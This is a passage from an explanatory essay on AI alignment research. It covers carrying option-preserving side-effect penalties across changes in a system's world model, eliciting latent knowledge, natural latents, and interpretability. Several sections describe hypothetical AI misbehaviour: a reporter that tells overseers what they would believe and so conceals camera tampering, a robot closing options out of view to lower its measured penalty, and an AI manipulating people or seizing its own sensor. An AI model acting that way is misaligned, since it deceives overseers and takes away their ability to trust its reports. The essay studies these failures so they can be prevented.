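For the outcomes that the measure counts, the machine strictly needs only to group situations as people's values do. A machine with alien concepts would meet this requirement if its groups matched people's in every situation it might encounter. Designers can check this only in the situations they examine, so human concepts are the safer choice in practice. Peng and colleagues note, however, that some features, such as relative position, are hard to express in text, and people may value how a room is arranged without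 being able to say why. Their behaviour can still reveal such preferences.

### New concepts and new options

People also acquire new concepts. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould on a culture plate was killing the bacteria around it, and the mould was later found to produce penicillin. Until then, bacteriologists regarded a mouldy plate as spoiled. A laboratory robot that threw the plate away would have removed a very important option that they did not yet recognize.

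*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* allows people's goals to change, but only among the possible goals in the robot's model. One of its axioms is that adding a goal a person cannot attain leaves their power unchanged. This is reasonable in itself, since thinking of something impossible makes nobody weaker, but it can hide a loss. Suppose the robot has destroyed the only mould that produces penicillin, and someone then adds "make penicillin" to the list of goals. The person's measured power stays the same. If the robot had kept the mould, adding the goal would have raised the power of someone with two other goals from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, assuming all three goals were certain to succeed.

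Asking people again as their concepts change protects only what still exists. A designer could also keep some detail that nobody yet cares about, but then dust patterns would count as options again. Nehring and Puppe's weights on attributes offer a compromise. The designer could give "vase intact" and "vase broken" a weight of 1 each, and have all the details without a known use share a total weight of 0.1. Breaking the vase then loses a weight of 1, while varnishing the floor loses less than 0.1, however many dust patterns there are. This would discourage an agent from destroying unnamed detail on a large scale, but it would do little to protect a single culture plate, whose share of the 0.1 would be tiny.

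## Ontology identification and options that survive a change of world model

A designer who knows which distinctions to count still has to locate them in the system's own model of the world, which changes as the system learns. A robot whose model contains only molecules can't use "vase intact" unless something picks out the arrangements of molecules in which the vase is intact. Ontology identification is the task of finding the things in a system's world model that a human-specified goal refers to.

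### The diamond maximizer

The usual example is a machine that should turn as much matter as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a reference site founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses diamond because chemistry defines it exactly, as carbon atoms each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if they do, they may not know how the machine's model represents it.

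In the article's thought experiment, the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They give the machine unlimited computing power and let it consider only universes of indivisible atoms, in which carbon is type 6. Its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others. The machine then observes our universe, where atoms have parts. People would want it to work out that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to go on making diamonds. But none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. In the simplest atomic universe that fits the evidence, a gigantic computer built of indivisible atoms simulates nuclear physics and controls what the machine's webcam shows. The machine would therefore try to make more diamond in the universe around that computer, and it is unclear what it would do in ours.

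A machine that can consider every computer program as a hypothesis avoids this mistake, but there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside a program that predicts the webcam well. Rewarding pictures of diamonds would only lead the machine to take control of the webcam. Telling it to consult its programmers when in doubt may not help either, because it would also have to find the programmers in its new model.

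A penalty for lost options would fail in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a robot accepts nuclear physics, but its designer listed the options as arrangements of indivisible atoms. The robot gives every such arrangement a probability of practically 0. Relative reachability subtracts 0 from 0 for each option, so the penalty is 0 whatever the robot does. The sum over goals in Heitzig and Potham's measure is also 0 after every act, so it no longer favours one act over another. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of what might happen to a utility function when an agent's ontology changes. The most dangerous outcome in the ranking is that the function becomes very noisy in a way that people have difficulty detecting. A vanished penalty would be hard to detect too, because a robot that causes no side effects also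 has a penalty of 0.

Arbital points out that a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found a new theory of what they are made of, so new physics is not the most likely trigger for a change of world model.

### De Blanc's procedure

The first method for carrying a goal from one model to another came from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and each state produces a sensor reading. The agent has an old model with a utility function, U₀, and a more accurate new model without one. The procedure has five steps:

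1. Set up a table φ that gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(o | s) that it corresponds to the old state o. Set up another table for translating old states into new ones.
2. For every action, translate each new state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same in the other direction.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict after translation.
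4. Add up all the errors and adjust both tables until the total stops falling.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds:

U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)

The error in steps 2 and 3 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is 0 if they are identical. Steps 2 and 3 amount to an approximate form of bisimulation, in which each model should be able to simulate the other.

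In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best table the procedure found maps the new ends to the old ends, the new second place to the old second and the new fourth place to the old third. The new middle place maps to the old second place with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right-hand end therefore keeps utility 1 and every other place has utility 0, as one would hope.

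De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is intractable for large models. It requires both models to have the same actions, sensors and time steps. The search can also stop at a table that small adjustments can't improve even though a better one exists, so the corridor result is the best of ten runs from random starting points. Because the method sums errors over all states, parts of the model with more states have more influence on the table, so the dust in the room would count for more here too.

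Sensor readings are the one part of a model that stays the same when the rest changes, so a designer could avoid translation by defining options in terms of them, as empowerment does. But de Blanc objects to goals defined by an agent's inputs, because those inputs are only a proxy for the changes people want in the world. A robot that put a screen in front of its own camera could produce thousands of different readings, and its empowerment would rise even if the vase were broken.

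### Two changes of model in the room

A designer can translate options instead of a single goal by treating each option as a utility function that equals 1 in the states that belong to the option and 0 elsewhere, then translating each function separately into the new world model. An option is then open to the extent that the agent can reach states in the new model where the translated function has a high value.

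Suppose the robot starts with the vase-only model and learns to tell the eight dust patterns apart. The new model only splits old states. All eight states with an intact vase correspond to "intact" and the other eight to "broken", so the penalties stay at 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0 for varnishing the floor. If the camera shows only the condition of the vase, de Blanc's procedure also selects the table with this correspondence, because no other table has a smaller error. The error is still 48 bits for each action, because the old model cannot predict which dust pattern will follow, and this adds log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for each of the 16 states.

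Pärnpuu classes changes like this as the easiest, because a "bridge law" connects each old category with new ones. For example, the molecular theory of heat connects temperature with the motion of molecules. Cases are harder when very different states realize the same category, as with pain in a human and in a chimpanzee. In the hardest cases, the old concepts have no logical counterpart in the new theory. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, counts the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's as one of these.

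Now suppose the robot's new model replaces "intact" and "broken" rather than splitting them. The two new variables are whether the ceramic is in one piece and whether it holds water.

| New state | Old state |
|---|---|
| One piece, holds water | Intact |
| Several pieces, holds no water | Broken |
| One piece, leaks through a hole in the base | Unclear |
| Several pieces glued together, holds water | Unclear |

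If the robot drills a permanent hole in the vase's base, the penalty depends on how the table classifies the result. It is 0 if a drilled vase counts as intact, 0.5 if broken, and 0.25 if half of each. The owner's plans might settle which classification is right, since fresh flowers need water and dried ones do not, but closer study of the ceramic would not. Arbital makes the same point about carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Whether a diamond made of it counts as diamond depends on what the person who set the goal wanted diamonds for.

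A cautious designer might count "intact" as open only if the robot can reach a clearly intact state. Drilling would then have a penalty of 0.5. But if the vase is an heirloom that someone glued together years ago, "intact" is out of reach from the start, so smashing it would have a penalty of 0. Treating the unclear states as a third option raises that penalty to 1/3, but the designer then has to decide how many kinds of unclear state to distinguish, which brings back the problem of counting.

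Some distinctions depend on an object's history as well as its present condition. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes someone who secretly replaces a chair with a lookalike. An AI that models the world as constantly changing fields might have no concept of "the same chair", but it would still be wrong to answer that the chair has just been standing there. If a robot smashed the heirloom and put a perfect copy in its place, neither of the room's models would record a loss.

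An old category may also refer to something that does not exist, as with the ghosts in John Wentworth's objection to attainable utility. Options defined by such a category can sometimes still survive. Christiano and colleagues consider people who believe that a miasma in the air causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should tell these people that there was miasma, because the pattern they have noticed has a real cause. It should not tell them this if a poisoner made the guests ill. On that reading, the option of having a room free of miasma survives as the option of having one free of viruses.

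The new model could also drop a distinction. A model that recorded only the mass of ceramic in the room would merge the intact vase with the broken one, and no table could separate them again. The robot would have a reason to reject such a model because it would predict the camera images badly, but this protects only distinctions that show up in the sensor data. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term predictions from principles about memes and sociology that don't include what individual people believe or prefer. Its model might have no variable for whether a particular person can still leave their job.

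### One goal compared with many options

A list of options is in some respects easier to carry over than a goal. The measure depends on which states are distinct, not on how much each is valued, so certain errors don't affect it. Suppose the robot can switch a lamp on and off but has no sensor that detects the light. De Blanc's procedure uses only the structure of the two models, so a table that swaps "on" and "off" fits as well as the correct one. With the swapped table, a robot whose goal was to keep the lamp on would keep it off. A measure that counts both conditions gives the same result with either table.

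A penalty also keeps an agent close to conditions that people already understand, while a diamond maximizer would search for the most extreme arrangement its definition allows. Under ordinary conditions, few vases are borderline cases. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

An option measure is difficult to carry over because it needs a correct definition of everything that people might come to want, whereas the diamond maximizer needs only one definition. If a designer carries over 100 distinctions and each has an independent 99% chance of being translated correctly, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 37%. One bad translation leaves the other 99 options protected, which is better than a bad translation of a single goal. But an agent that searches for plans with a small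 penalty will tend to find plans that cause damage where the translation is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues suggest shortening the list by asking only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. An AI would use the answers to keep people safe while it acquired resources and influence on their behalf, and people would decide later how to use both. The AI would need to know that people would be unhappy to end up without power, but not what they will want. This may well protect general abilities, such as being able to pay for things or take part in decisions. It does little for things that money cannot replace, such as the heirloom or the only mould that produces penicillin. Christiano and colleagues also warn that an AI might find it easier to manipulate future people into being pleased than to preserve their options, so they propose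 that people outside each possible future judge it.

A change of world model can also affect whose options count. Arbital compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees, whose brains have many of the parts of a human brain but a smaller frontal cortex and no capacity for recursive language. If a system redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities, the new definition determines whether a chimpanzee is a person, and therefore whether its options count in a measure that adds up each person's power.

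### Asking the system what it knows

One could also train the system to answer questions in human terms instead of constructing a table, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an imaginary building called the SmartVault is full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. An AI system searches for a sequence of actions after which the camera will show the diamond in its place. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system's predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the images correctly, so it contains that information somewhere. Another component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

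Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and answers from those. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the images and the actions, and outputs that as its answer. Both reporters give the same answers to questions where people know the truth, so training on those questions cannot distinguish them. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistakes.

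In the room, suppose that the designer calculates the penalty from the reporter's answers to the question "Can the vase still be intact?"

| What the robot has done | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, penalty 0 | Yes, penalty 0 |
| Broken the vase in full view | No, penalty 0.5 | No, penalty 0.5 |
| Broken the vase and put a photograph of it in front of the camera | No, penalty 0.5 | Yes, penalty 0 |

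Questions about options are riskier than questions about diamonds, because the human simulator can get them wrong without any tampering. It takes effort to make a fake diamond look real, but an option can disappear without any visible change. For example, if the robot melts the only key to the vase's cupboard out of the camera's view, the cupboard looks the same as before, so the simulator would still report that the vase could be put on the table. A robot that chose plans by their measured penalty would therefore have an incentive to close options where people could not see.

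Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that always produces the translator, and tried to find a counterexample to each proposal. One proposal was to improve the training data by having people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to label anything they care about. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for this part of the problem, where the predictor reasons with an unfamiliar model and the main difficulty is matching that model to the human one.

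Other proposals penalize features that the human simulator should have:

- **Complexity.** The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only to describe how each human concept appears in the predictor. But a larger predictor can make the translator more complicated without making the simulator any more so, and eventually the simulator is the simpler of the two.
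- **Use of late results.** The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a robber takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the predicted images. But if the robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently, it is settled what people will believe before it is settled whether the theft happens.

Paul Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then held a competition. In the first round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 for proposals from eight of them.

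### Whether the matching can be automated

There is an argument that no automatic method can do this reliably. Suppose a method starts from a limited set of cases that people can judge with certainty, such as whether the vase is intact in ordinary rooms. It produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer yes when the true answer is no, and to answer yes correctly in at least one case outside the set. One could add the new cases to the set and run the method again, and the set could keep growing this way because no round introduces a false yes. If the method never gets stuck, it will eventually judge every case correctly, including cases so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them.

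This seems unlikely to work, because how people revise a concept depends on what they value. Imagine an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, but it cannot digest any food on Earth, so it starves. Nobody would object if the same thing happened to a diamond. The original judgements concerned plain facts about ordinary cases, so it is hard to see how the method could have learned from them that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds.

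Defenders of automation can answer that the set could stop growing where the clear cases end, and the reporter could label any case beyond that point unclear. A planner that has to keep a diamond safe would then choose a plan for which the answer is clearly yes. Sceptics can reply that recognizing where the clear cases end also takes knowledge of people's values. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would examine the mirrored dog and call it healthy.

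Nobody has turned the sceptical argument into a proof, and it makes the strong assumption that the method never gets stuck. The argument gives no reason to doubt that a system could learn to recognize intact vases in most rooms. But this defence works better for a goal than for an option measure. A planner with one goal needs only one clearly good plan, so it can avoid the unclear cases. An option measure has to classify everything that each act, including doing nothing, would leave possible, and the room with the heirloom contains an unclear case from the start.

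### Research in 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a graph of variables that influence one another, and call an answer honest if it is the value that the agent considers most probable. A variable is latent for people if they cannot observe it directly, as Neptune was when astronomers could only infer its position from the orbit of Uranus. Whether an option is still open is often latent in this sense.

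They prove two results about agents that perform optimally under the feedback they receive:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers.

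The first result is a particular problem for options, because people who judge from camera images whether a vase can go back on the table will be wrong whenever the key has disappeared out of view, and an agent could easily learn that pattern of error. The second result applies to training strategies that do not favor one agent over another when both perform equally well, so it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. In one example from 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain the internal activity of other models.

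*MechELK* (2026) takes the internal route. It looks for a direction in a language model's internal state that tracks what the model knows, and adds a multiple of that direction while the model is producing an answer:

h → h + λ · v

Here h is the internal state at one layer, v is the direction in which it is pushed, and λ is the strength of the push. Researchers choose λ by testing it on questions whose answers are already known. These tests don't show whether the same value works on questions people cannot check, such as whether an option has closed where they can't observe it.

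*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) changes the training instead. A language model is trained under oversight of varying quality and receives that quality as an input. Users can then request the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. No ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the model has to extrapolate. It might extrapolate to the truth, or only to what a more attentive person watching the same camera would believe.

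Friedl and colleagues' results cover only agents that share people's variables. They assume that every question refers to one variable in a common language, which they say sets aside the mismatch between ontologies. Without that assumption, they write, it is unclear what an honest answer would be if the question concerns something with no counterpart in the agent's model. A robot that models only pieces and leaks would face this problem if the owner of the drilled vase asked whether the vase was still intact.

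## Whether machines and people divide the world alike

Transferring options from one world model to another would be much easier if machines and people divided the world into the same things. A robot that learned about rooms by itself would then form a concept close to "intact vase", and its designer would only have to find that concept. Theorists have worked out conditions under which this is guaranteed, and others have measured how far it happens in practice.

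### Natural latents

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that the physical world lends itself to summaries, because most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. The second is that the summaries that remain useful are largely the concepts people use every day. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use them. Wentworth told AXRP (2022) that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world.

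Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to the way babies learn words. A handful of examples is enough, so a baby must have narrowed down what a word could refer to before hearing it. To find out when agreement of this kind is guaranteed, they consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ that an agent uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

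- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once an agent knows Λ, observing one part tells it nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and apart from the temperature, two distant chunks have practically nothing in common. A vase can work the same way if a fall always shatters both halves, in unrelated patterns. Someone who sees only the left half then knows whether the vase is broken, but learns nothing about how the cracks run on the right.

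Two agents can make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's variable satisfies mediation, so it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever such variable the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's variable is a natural latent.

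The proof starts from the fact that the second agent's variable must capture everything the two parts share. If the first agent's variable can be worked out from each part alone, the two parts share it, so the second agent's variable must contain it. Conversely, the second agent could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as its variable, since both satisfy mediation trivially. For the first agent's variable to be contained in the second's in both cases, it must be recoverable from each part.

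The result also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, a person who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

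The guarantee weakens quickly when the parts are poor evidence. Suppose two sensors each report the condition of the vase correctly 90% of the time, and the vase is equally likely to be intact or broken. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the guarantee holds only to within 0.94 bits, while the vase's condition carries 1 bit of information.

### Which parts of the room to compare

In the room with the vase and the dust, the natural latent depends on which two observations one compares. The table covers the case where the robot has not acted yet and every photograph is sharp enough to show the dust pattern.

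| The two observations | Natural latent | Values |
|---|---|---|
| The left and right halves of the vase | Condition of the vase | 2 |
| Two photographs of the floor, with the dust lying still | Dust pattern | 8 |
| Two photographs of the whole room, with the dust lying still | Condition of the vase and dust pattern | 16 |
| Two photographs of the whole room, with the dust drifting quickly | Condition of the vase | 2 |

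The first three rows give the vase-only, dust-only and fine representations. Each is natural for some pair of observations, so the formalism gives no basis for preferring one of the three designers' representations over the others.

The last row is more encouraging because drifting dust drops out without anyone having to judge it unimportant, as would the air molecules in Krakovna's objection. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case, in which a system runs until its state splits into a part that stays the same and a part that gets scrambled. The part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and the later state. But dust that lies still lasts as long as the vase, so this test treats the two alike.

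Part of the proof still applies when the dust lies still. Photographs of the whole room then also share the dust pattern, so "intact" is not a natural latent for them. But either photograph shows whether the vase is intact, so by the first half of the proof, "intact" is a function of whatever variable the robot uses, as long as that variable accounts for everything the photographs share. The robot's model therefore contains the distinction, but there are about 10.5 billion ways to group 16 states, and the theorem does not identify the right one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

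Machines may not share some human concepts. If a robot swaps an heirloom vase for a perfect copy, a photograph taken afterwards does not show whether the vase is the original. Concepts such as justice probably depend on social instincts with a long evolutionary history, so we have less reason to expect a machine to arrive at them than at the concept of a tree.

### Agents that want different things

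The theorem assumes that an agent can store everything the two parts share. Real agents have to leave things out, and what they leave out may depend on what they want. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, examines when agents with different utility functions prefer to keep the same information. In its model, an agent sees the state of the world, stores one of a limited number of signals, and then acts on the signal alone.

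Without further assumptions, machines and people hardly ever divide the world alike. David Blackwell proved that one way of storing information is at least as good as another for every utility function only if the second can be produced from the first by discarding or scrambling information. The 16 states of the room can be divided between two signals in 32,767 ways, and each way is the best for some utility function.

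Agents can agree on how to divide the world if they share one in which many situations and actions lead to the same outcomes, and they care only about the outcomes. One of the post's examples amounts to a set of locks, each with one of four shapes and one of five colours, in all twenty combinations. A tool that matches a lock's shape works 99% of the time, and one that matches its colour always works. An agent that can store only four signals should sort the locks by shape, because sorting by colour would leave at least one of the five colours without a tool. An agent that can store five should sort them by colour. The best way to sort the locks is the same whatever the agent wants to get by opening them.

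All the agents with four signals therefore agree, and so do all the agents with five, but a lock's colour can't be inferred from its shape. People and a machine with a larger memory could differ in the same way. The post's author built the example to show that this can happen and leaves open how often real environments are like it. The model also has no notion of distance between parts of the world, which natural latents rely on. The post concludes that agents facing the same environment will almost always share some preferences about what to keep.

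### Measuring agreement between models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some are trained on images and others on text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

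Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the original test. They fed 1,024 images to vision models and the matching texts to language models, which gave them 204 pairs of models to compare. They used two kinds of score:

- Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all 1,024 items.
- Neighbour overlap takes the ten items closest to a given item in each model and measures how many of them are the same.

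Raw CKA is misleading because unrelated representations score higher when they have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score. Neighbour overlap has less of the first problem, since unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours (10 in 1,023) however wide they are.

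To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the score many times. They took as a threshold τ the score that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and rescaled the real score s:

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

For example, the correction turns a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 into 0.17. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models became more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

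Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of this. They show that applying the correction to the best match over all layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so it is still unclear whether models agree on the overall pattern. They do not dispute that models agree about neighbours.

Agreement about neighbours would not be enough for an option measure. Under the version of relative reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state, two machines could both place dust patterns closer together than an intact and a broken vase, yet still assign different amounts of credit.

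| Distances | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between two dust patterns | 0.1 | 2 |
| Between an intact and a broken vase | 5 | 3 |
| Penalty for act A: break the vase | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Penalty for act B: varnish the floor | 0.08 | 0.76 |

If the differences in the vase and the dust are added together, both machines rank every state's neighbours in the same order. Their neighbour overlap is therefore perfect, even though they differ on which act does more damage.

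### Human data and human scales

Models may also agree because of their training data rather than because of how nature is divided. They learn from photographs, text and code that people made, about objects of a size that people handle. Combining more datasets gives a fuller picture of the world as people record it, but people still chose the instruments and what to record. If so, a model trained on very different data could learn different concepts.

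*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random, untrained weights. Untrained models have not learned any concepts, so a high score alone is not evidence that two models share them. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared statistics of language.

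*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts from the same topic clustered together in three of the four models tested, but synonyms did so in only one. If the models shared meanings, one would expect synonyms to cluster best. The result is consistent with models having learned which words tend to occur together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the measured agreement may come from chance correlations, and calls for tests of how a model uses its representations in a task.

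Critics also question the example of temperature, because someone has to choose to describe a gas in chunks of many molecules and over times long enough for it to settle. An observer who could follow single molecules for a billionth of a second would find temperature a poor summary. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that chaos soon destroys the usable information in the molecules' exact positions, for people and machines alike. This answer is convincing for gases but much less so for vases, because their details last.

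Machines may divide the world as people do because they were trained on human data. That explanation is less of a problem for measuring options than for the hypothesis. A side-effect penalty needs the distinctions people make, whether or not they exist in nature, and human records are a good source of them. The worry is that machines that learn mainly from something else, such as years of readings from their own instruments, may not learn these distinctions.

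### Comparing machines with people

Agreement between two models is only indirect evidence about people, so some researchers compare models with brain activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out the reasoning that if larger and better-trained models approach a true picture of the world, and brains share that picture, those models should also be more similar to brains.

Another method is to ask people which of three things is the odd one out, and see whether a machine chooses the same one. Consider three photographs of the room:

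1. The vase is intact and the dust is in pattern 3.
2. The vase is intact and the dust is in pattern 4.
3. The vase is broken and the dust is in pattern 3.

Most people would choose the third. A program that compares the photographs pixel by pixel might choose the second, because of the dust. Such tests are closer to what an option measure needs, because the answers show which differences people treat as large. But the answers depend on people's purposes, so a detective looking for footprints might well choose the second photograph too.

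### Reading a model's own distinctions

Researchers can look inside a model for the distinctions it makes instead of comparing scores. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is easier than most of the field had believed. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run out of space. Their best-known evidence was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent disorder to flaws in that model's architecture and to weak tools. In an improved version with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

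Some of the language-model evidence comes from Cammarata's colleagues. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that individual neurons can be described concisely and that these descriptions help predict when the neurons fire. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, according to inneratom-ai (2026) in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Tigges and colleagues' model could also do without most of its neurons at any given moment. When they kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of the model in use, its prediction error rose by 2.9%.

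That figure came from a single model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 others, allowing each the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, because it has so many more in total. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but the number someone would have to read grows with the size of the model.

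Others are more sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models.

Even if Cammarata is right, people may understand a distinction that they wouldn't use themselves. On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. People can understand that distinction, but nobody would count "something V-shaped is in the room" as an option worth keeping. A model could consist entirely of such neurons, and people could still understand all of it.

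Practical tests suggest that human labels are still useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what makes them fire and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. A designer who wanted a detector for broken vases might do best by collecting pictures of broken vases.

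Another approach translates a model's internal activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculations. In the room example, such a tool might reveal, before the robot acts, that its plan involves breaking the vase. It would avoid relying on the trained reporter used in eliciting latent knowledge, which may report what people would believe rather than what the model represents.

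Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of work priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to seek a full account of how models work and has moved towards research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Full accounts have proved difficult. Translation into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

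These tools would need to be more reliable to support a penalty for lost options than to support a monitor. A monitor that misses some cases can still be useful alongside other safeguards, but an agent that minimizes a penalty will tend to exploit errors in the readout.

### The same concepts and different counts

Suppose all of this succeeds and a robot's concepts match its owner's exactly. Both have the concept "intact vase", and both can tell the eight dust patterns apart. Relative reachability over their 16 shared states still penalizes varnishing the floor more than breaking the vase.

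Human concepts don't determine how finely to count options. Suppose a house has one piano and thirty teaspoons. If the options are "play music" and "stir tea", a robot removes one option by destroying either the piano or all the spoons. If each object is a separate option, destroying the spoons removes 30 out of 31. The owner and the robot share every concept in both lists. Weights on attributes could correct the second list, but shared concepts don't determine what the weights should be.

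Photographs of a room don't show which things in it matter to its owner. One owner may love a vase, while another may want the same vase broken. Photographs of their two rooms could be identical, so a robot couldn't tell from them which owner it was working for.

A machine might learn what its owner cares about from other observations. If the owner speaks fondly of the vase on Monday and again on Thursday, either conversation is enough to show that the owner likes it, and the liking may be close to a natural latent between the two. A language model trained on a lot of writing about people could also guess that most of them care more about vases than about dust. In both cases the machine would be learning what people value, which measuring options was supposed to make unnecessary. It would also learn only what they value now, since the conversations may contain no evidence of what the owner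 will want in ten years.
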